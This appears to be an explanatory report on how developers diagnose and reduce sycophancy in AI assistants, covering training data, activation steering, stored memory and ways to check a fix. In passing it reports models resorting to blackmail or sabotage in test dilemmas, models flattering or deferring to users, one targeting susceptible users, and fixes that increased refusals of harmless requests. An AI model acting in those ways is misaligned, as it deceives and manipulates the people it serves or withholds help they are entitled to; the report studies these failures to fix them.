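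*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a different fault. In fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage to reach its goals. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. Training it on answers that also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these answers lowered it to about 1%. However, training on dilemmas so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

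The researchers then tried conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. These achieved about the same result as the large set with roughly 1/28 of the text, and also improved results on the broader audit. Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

Wei and colleagues' examples give the right choice without a reason, so they are more like the training that carried over poorly. A developer could add conversations in which someone asks whether to praise a friend's hopeless business plan, and the model explains why honest criticism would help the friend more. This is promising, but Kutasov and colleagues did not study sycophancy, so it needs to be tested separately.

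Their work also suggests a way to address habits learned from human text. They think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained a model on invented documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then fine-tuned them identically, and the models ended up with different values. Documents in which advisers give unwelcome but useful verdicts might therefore help later anti-sycophancy training carry over to new situations, though neither study tried this.

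These successes are not yet the norm. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer should therefore train on several kinds of sycophancy, such as agreeing with users' factual claims, praising their work and taking their side in disputes, and keep at least one kind only for testing.

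The testing should also cover side effects. In a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues' agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best method that passed every check closed 16.7% of the gap on sycophancy and delusion. Another closed 64.5%, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused more harmless requests. The model's average score for needless refusal rose only from 1.01 to 1.87 on a scale that runs to 10, so a developer with a serious sycophancy problem might reasonably have accepted that method.

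### How steering works

Activation steering can change a model's answers without retraining it. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) used a standard version of the method in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*.

1. They collected 100 questions in which the user states a false belief, each with one answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it.
2. They ran both answers through the model and recorded its activations at one layer, averaged over the words of the answer.
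3. They subtracted the average for the correcting answers from the average for the endorsing ones. The result is the direction, d.
4. As the model wrote new answers, they changed its activations, h, to

h′ = h + α × d / (length of d).

A positive α pushes the model towards the endorsing answers and a negative one pushes it away.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for endorsing answers and (0, 5) for correcting ones. The direction is the difference, (3, −4), which has length 5, so one unit of it is (0.6, −0.8). With α at −2, an activation of (2, 1) becomes (0.8, 2.6), which is closer to the average for correcting answers. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

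Steering requires access to the model's internals, which the customers of a commercial assistant usually lack.

A developer can also steer during training. In Chen and colleagues' best method for sycophancy, the model learned to imitate a copy of itself that was steered away from sycophancy. The finished model then needs no steering when it runs. Self-distillation alone closed 18.7% of the gap, and the method with steering closed 26.4%, so steering probably accounts for much of the difference.

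### What steering changes besides sycophancy

Some of the reported effects are large. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that steering reduced deference to authority in all 30 combinations of model and prompt it tested. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 76.5% to 24.3%. The three models that did best each still gave sycophantic answers about 25% of the time.

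According to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), Anthropic's 2025 research on persona vectors found directions for traits including sycophancy and used them to monitor and change a model's behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* found that ready-made directions for critical roles reduced sycophancy about as well as a direction built for that purpose. This raises the possibility that steering makes a model more critical of everyone, including users who are right.

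*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that subtracting the direction that pushes a model towards agreement also made the model less likely to agree with correct statements. The model's activations differed between deserved and sycophantic agreement, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Fein and colleagues had found much the same problem in preference models.

An invented example shows how costly this can be. Suppose steering cuts agreement with users who are wrong from 40% to 20%, and agreement with users who are right from 95% to 75%. If users are right 80% of the time, the model's overall error rate rises from 12% to 24%:

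before: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%

after: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 25% = 24%

Sycophancy has halved and the assistant makes twice as many mistakes.

More precise directions may avoid this. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) separates cases where a model abandons a correct answer under pressure from cases where it corrects a wrong one, and uses simple classifiers to find where in the model to intervene. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* leaves open whether such methods would pass its test.

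There may also be no single direction to remove. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate directions for agreement and praise. Subtracting only the agreement direction might therefore give the gag-gift seller a frank verdict with the same compliments. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no direction that would stop two models from giving in when users push back.

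Steering can also change apparently unrelated behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how 67 behaviours affected one another in three open models and found side effects throughout. In some pairs, steering towards behaviour A increased B, while steering towards B reduced A. Comparing the behaviours' steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so a developer can't assume that two behaviours are independent because their directions look different. The paper found another way to forecast many side effects before steering, which could help a developer decide what to test.

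Steering a model too strongly damages its writing. In Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues' experiment, Mistral 7B's output broke down once the steering strength α reached 6 in either direction, while Llama 3.1 8B's held up until about 20 in the positive direction. A strength that is safe for one model may therefore be too high for another.

### Does either fix survive memory and long conversations?

One study has directly tested steering with stored memory, and its results are discouraging. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues steered four small open models on MemSyco-Bench, the benchmark Xiang and colleagues used to show that stored beliefs mislead models. They ran 600 paired tests comparing subtraction of the steering direction with no steering, and none showed a significant reduction in sycophancy after correction for the number of tests.

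The most hopeful result came from Llama 3.1 8B with a filter on its memories, where steering lowered sycophancy from 35.8% to 31.3%. This drop could have been chance, but each rate was uncertain by about 8 points, so the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Adding the direction made two of the models clearly more sycophantic on factual questions, so the direction was connected to the behaviour, but subtracting it did not reliably undo the influence of the memories.

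The filter had a larger effect. It used another model to label each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, then kept, reworded or dropped the memory depending on the question. Without steering, the filter reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four models. On Llama, average accuracy was 44% with the filter and 13.5% when the researchers removed every memory, because many of the tasks required knowing something about the user.

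These results differ sharply from the 52-point fall on the same Llama model when the pressure came from an authority in the prompt. The two studies found their steering directions in different ways, so the memories may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, developers shouldn't assume steering that works on a stranger's message will also work when the assistant has stored notes.

Nobody appears to have published a test of synthetic data with persistent memory. There also doesn't seem to be a test of either synthetic data or activation steering in conversations as long as the 40 messages someone might spend refining a business plan. Wei and colleagues used single messages, Chen and colleagues' conversations stopped at five turns, and Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues left the conversation transcripts out of their prompts.

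In Wei and colleagues' data, the invented users were all strangers who gave their opinion in the same message as the question. A model trained on this data might learn to discount "I agree with the claim" but still defer to a stored note that the user is certain of it. If undue agreement grows over a relationship, training on examples about strangers might reduce only the part that the model shows to strangers and regular users alike.

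A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same claims. For one copy, the user's opinion would always appear in the current message. For the other, it would appear in the current message, in a stored note or 30 messages earlier. Running the relationship test on both would show whether the extra variety helps. The training data should also include notes that ought to change the answer, such as a nut allergy or a limited budget, because a model trained without them could learn to ignore its memory completely.

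## What a wrong diagnosis costs and how to check a fix

A team may mistake a learned habit of sycophancy for client capture, or mistake an effect of the AI's relationship with a user for a fault in training. It can detect either error by measuring sycophancy toward strangers and known users separately.

### Treating a learned habit as capture

Suppose an assistant agrees too readily with 30% of strangers and 31% of known users. Its team blames long relationships, so it moves users to a new instance every month, wipes their stored notes and limits what each account can spend. Afterwards, the assistant agrees too readily with 30% of each group. It still calls the gag-gift seller's plan brilliant, and the seller has to explain the costs and suppliers again.

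A team can recognize this error if strangers get as much flattery after the memory wipe as they did before it. A team that tracks only its regular users could miss this, because the wipe makes them all strangers to the AI and leaves nobody to compare them with. The team therefore needs to record, before the wipe, how often the AI flatters strangers.

The error is easy to make because agreement looks like an attempt to please. An adviser who flatters to keep a client happy should be franker when the client will never see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They asked the models factual questions to which the user had endorsed a wrong answer. Some prompts said the user would see the reply, and others said only an independent grader would. The user's mistake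 shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases.

The models also followed the same false claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, than when it came from the user. They seem to treat what a user says as evidence and give it too much weight, and no change to their relationship with the user would correct that. The experiment is limited because both kinds of prompt told the model that only factual accuracy counted, which may have suppressed any tendency to please, and because multiple-choice questions are very different from business plans.

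### Treating a relationship effect as a training fault

In the opposite case, regular users complain of flattery and the team retrains the model with better raters. Undue agreement with strangers falls from 20% to 8%, and the model passes its launch tests, which are all zero-shot. But among users with stored notes, the rate falls only from 45% to 41%, and the complaints continue.

Here the sign is a gap between the two groups that remains or grows after the fix. In this example, it grows from 25 points to 33. The gap can be large. On the moral questions in MIST, one system's notes raised GPT-5.2's rate from about 1% to 41%. A team that measured only the rate without the notes would have concluded that there was nothing to fix.

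Ordinary tests miss the problem because they put the user's opinion in the message. Xiang and colleagues point out that when an assistant has memory, a user's belief can affect a later answer without being restated. Someone who once insisted that the gag gift couldn't fail might now ask only how much stock to order. The question contains no opinion, but a note in the assistant's memory about the user's confidence could still raise the number it recommends.

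The retraining still gives strangers franker answers, but it delays the fix that the complaining users needed. A team that responds to their complaints by training harder may end up with a model that contradicts everyone.

The results after a fix can be read as follows:

| Undue agreement with strangers | Undue agreement with known users | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls by a similar amount | A training fix has reduced a habit that both groups met |
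| Falls | Barely changes | A relationship effect remains, probably from notes or past conversations |
| Unchanged | Falls towards the strangers' rate | A relationship fix has worked, and a learned habit remains |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | After a relationship fix, the diagnosis was probably wrong. After a training fix, the fix itself has probably failed |

A team can often test a relationship fix before committing to it by copying the accounts of some consenting users, running the same questions on each copy with the notes on and then off, and comparing the answers. The test deletes nothing and is much quicker than retraining a model.

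### How much is a test worth?

Whether to test first depends on how likely the test is to change the choice of fix. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains, for public health studies, a method health economists use to value a test. The value is the expected result of choosing after the test minus the expected result of choosing now.

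For an illustration, let a fix be worth 10 if it fits the main cause and 1 if it doesn't, and let the chance that the relationship is the main cause be 30%. The averages are then:

- training-signal fix: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3
- relationship fix: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7
- perfect test, then the right fix: 10

Without a test, the team should choose the training-signal fix. A perfect test would raise the average from 7.3 to 10, so a test is worth at most 2.7. If the money and delay it requires outweigh that gain, the team should skip it.

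Real tests are sometimes wrong. If a test correctly identifies the main cause with probability a, whichever cause that is, acting on its result is worth 1 + 9a on average. The table shows how much more this is worth than the best choice without a test.

| Chance that the relationship is the main cause | Perfect test | 90% accurate | 80% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
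| 30% or 70% | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The zeros appear where no test result would give the team a good reason to switch fixes. If the chance that the relationship is the cause starts at 30%, a 70% accurate test that points to the relationship raises it only to 50%, which makes the two fixes equally good. Doctors face the same question with tuberculosis. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that if a patient would probably still need treatment after a negative result, the doctor should start treatment without the test.

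The cost of the test narrows the range further. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds, introduced by Pauker and Kassirer, and testing is worthwhile only between them. In this example, a 90% accurate test that costs 0.5 is worth running if the chance of a relationship cause is between about 16% and 84%. Below that range the team should fix the training signal without testing, and above it the team should fix the relationship without testing.

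The kind of mistake a test makes also matters. If there is a 30% chance that the relationship is the cause, a test that misses 40% of relationship causes but raises a false alarm in only 5% of other cases is worth 1.3. With those error rates swapped, it is worth less than 0.05, because false alarms would often lead the team to skip a training fix it needed. A team that initially suspects the training should therefore ask for strong evidence before blaming the relationship, especially if an unneeded memory wipe would do harm.

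### When both causes are present

The calculations so far assume one main cause, but many products probably have both. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models from five developers on the same questions with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Without the profile, rates of undue agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Placing the profile directly before the question raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

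For the average model, about a quarter of the undue agreement with a known user came from the profile, and the rest occurred without it. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were designed to invite agreement, so the proportions in a real product could be quite different.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that training is the only important cause, a 20% chance that the relationship is, and a 30% chance that both matter. Suppose also that if both matter, either fix alone is worth 5 and the two together are worth 10. The training-signal fix is then worth 6.7 on average and the relationship fix 4.0.

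The team could also apply both fixes without testing. If applying the second fix reduces the net value by 2, doing both is worth 8 whatever the cause, which is more than either fix alone. A perfect test would avoid that reduction in the 70% of cases that don't need the second fix, for an average of 9.4, so the test is now worth up to 1.4.

Doing both remains better than retraining alone as long as the loss from the second fix is less than 3.3. Better notes might well meet that condition, since they can keep most of what the assistant knows about its users, but fully wiping a companion app's memory probably would not.

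### A general chatbot without memory

Without stored notes or training on individual users, nothing about a person carries over from one conversation to the next. If there is a 5% chance that the AI's relationship with the user causes the sycophancy, a perfect test for that cause is worth only 0.45, and a 90% accurate test is worth nothing.

The stranger test should therefore come first, mainly to find out which kinds of question the model gets wrong and to provide a baseline. The first fix should be to the training signal, such as correcting the preference model if it scores undue agreement too highly. A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't change the training signal, but it can choose a less sycophantic model, and the range from 0.18% to 47.88% suggests that the choice matters a great deal.

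Something like a relationship can still develop, but only in long conversations. Users who followed a prompt to start a new conversation would lose nothing that the company had promised to save.

### A companion app that learns from its users

If a companion app has long memory and also trains on its users' approval, its sycophancy is likely to have both causes. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that commercial incentives and engagement metrics may make sycophancy a lasting trait of such products.

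There is some evidence that a model's behaviour can change over repeated contact. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks, with memory carried between sessions. Over time, the model asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, it also set boundaries or referred them elsewhere more often, rather than challenging what they said. The study didn't measure flattery directly, and without a comparison group that had no memory, it can't show whether memory caused the change. Still, the findings are a good reason to test a companion after several weeks of use as well as on the first day.

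The relationship test should come first, run with memory on and off, for ordinary users and for users who seem lonely or dependent. Williams and colleagues suggest that standard benchmarks did not detect their model targeting susceptible users because the prompts lacked the cues that triggered this behavior. They recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training. Only the developer can do this properly, because outsiders don't have those conversations.

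The developer should first take users' approval out of the reward. If it cleaned up the notes but left the reward unchanged, the next round of training could teach the model to exploit whatever notes remained. The developer should improve the notes soon after changing the reward, or before changing it if the model turns out to be frank whenever memory is off.

A compulsory memory wipe is a poor choice here, because many people use a companion for its memory of them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on these apps, recommends letting users delete memories and reset the relationship themselves, without guilt or emotional pressure. That respects their choice, but it would do little for users who enjoy the flattery and never use these options.

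### An AI reviewer paid by the firm it reviews

The third product is an AI reviewer that a company hires to assess its own accounts or safety records. Of the three products, this one is in the position most like the auditor's, although the fee goes to the vendor that supplies the reviewer. Like the auditors of AI companies described in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the vendor might believe that future work depends on favourable findings, and so might soften the reviewer's instructions or let the client write them.

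The first test is to run the same files, some with known faults, through the reviewer twice, once as the client has set it up and once under instructions from someone with no stake in the result. If the reviewer misses more of the faults under the client's setup, the client's control over it is part of the problem.

The model may also give way to the people it works with. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, gave models the role of a senior associate at an audit firm, in twelve settings from four model families. After the model had estimated a figure in a client's accounts, someone objected, without new evidence, that it was too high or too low. The models revised their estimates for the partner in charge, for colleagues and for a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings they did not for the client's chief financial officer. They revised less when offered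 a career benefit, and they described the offers as a threat to independence.

These models had apparently learned to be wary of clients but not of superiors. Their wariness of clients is less reassuring when a firm runs the model that reviews it, because its managers may then speak to the model as superiors rather than clients. Wang did not test that arrangement, so a buyer should test it before relying on the product, with objections from people in several roles and in both directions.

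The first fix is to have someone outside the reviewed firm's management choose the reviewer, write its instructions and decide who may challenge its findings. The Gujarat experiment supports this separation, though the reform also included checks on the auditors' work. Wang adds a useful rule that a finding should change only in response to new evidence. If the model still gives in to unsupported objections when someone independent controls the review, the remaining fault is in its training.

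### Checking the fix

The model should be tested with the same questions and the same mix of users before and after a fix, so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for a change in the model. The mix of users matters because, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, models agreed unduly with 34% of users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those who seemed open to it. If the second test had a larger share of open-minded users, a useless fix would look like a success.

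A test for known users should put the user's belief in the notes and leave it out of the message. *PersistBench* (2026) suitably defines failure as a stored belief or personal attribute improperly influencing an answer that should be neutral and factual. The test should also put the notes where the product puts them. The profile that added 7 points when placed directly before the question added only about 4 when a long run of unrelated science and maths separated the two, so a tester who buried the notes could underestimate their effect.

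Both groups should include users who are right, because needless disagreement, the opposite failure, appears only with them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a layout in which the user offers no answer, the correct answer or a wrong one. All three matter because a model trained on conversations in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems learned to confirm wrong answers too.

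There is a serious risk that a fix for sycophancy will also make a model disregard good sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted suggestions from a source described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, and half of the suggestions in the test were correct. The more that prompts and steering meant to reduce sycophancy lowered deference to the user, the more they tended to lower deference to good sources.

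A developer can measure whether a model accepts valid corrections by collecting questions it gets wrong and having a user supply the right answer. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 such cases. Models trained with its method accepted between 65% and 80% of the valid corrections. This rate is most useful when compared with the same model's rate before the fix, since some models often reject valid corrections even without it.

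The developer should repeat the whole check whenever the model or the memory system changes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, so a result could be several versions out of date within a year. Changes can interact, as they did in the April 2025 update, so the check has to run on the finished product, with the new model and the new memory system together. If the system accumulates notes about users, the developer should also repeat the check every few months, even without an update, because a user's file may have grown from three lines to three hundred.
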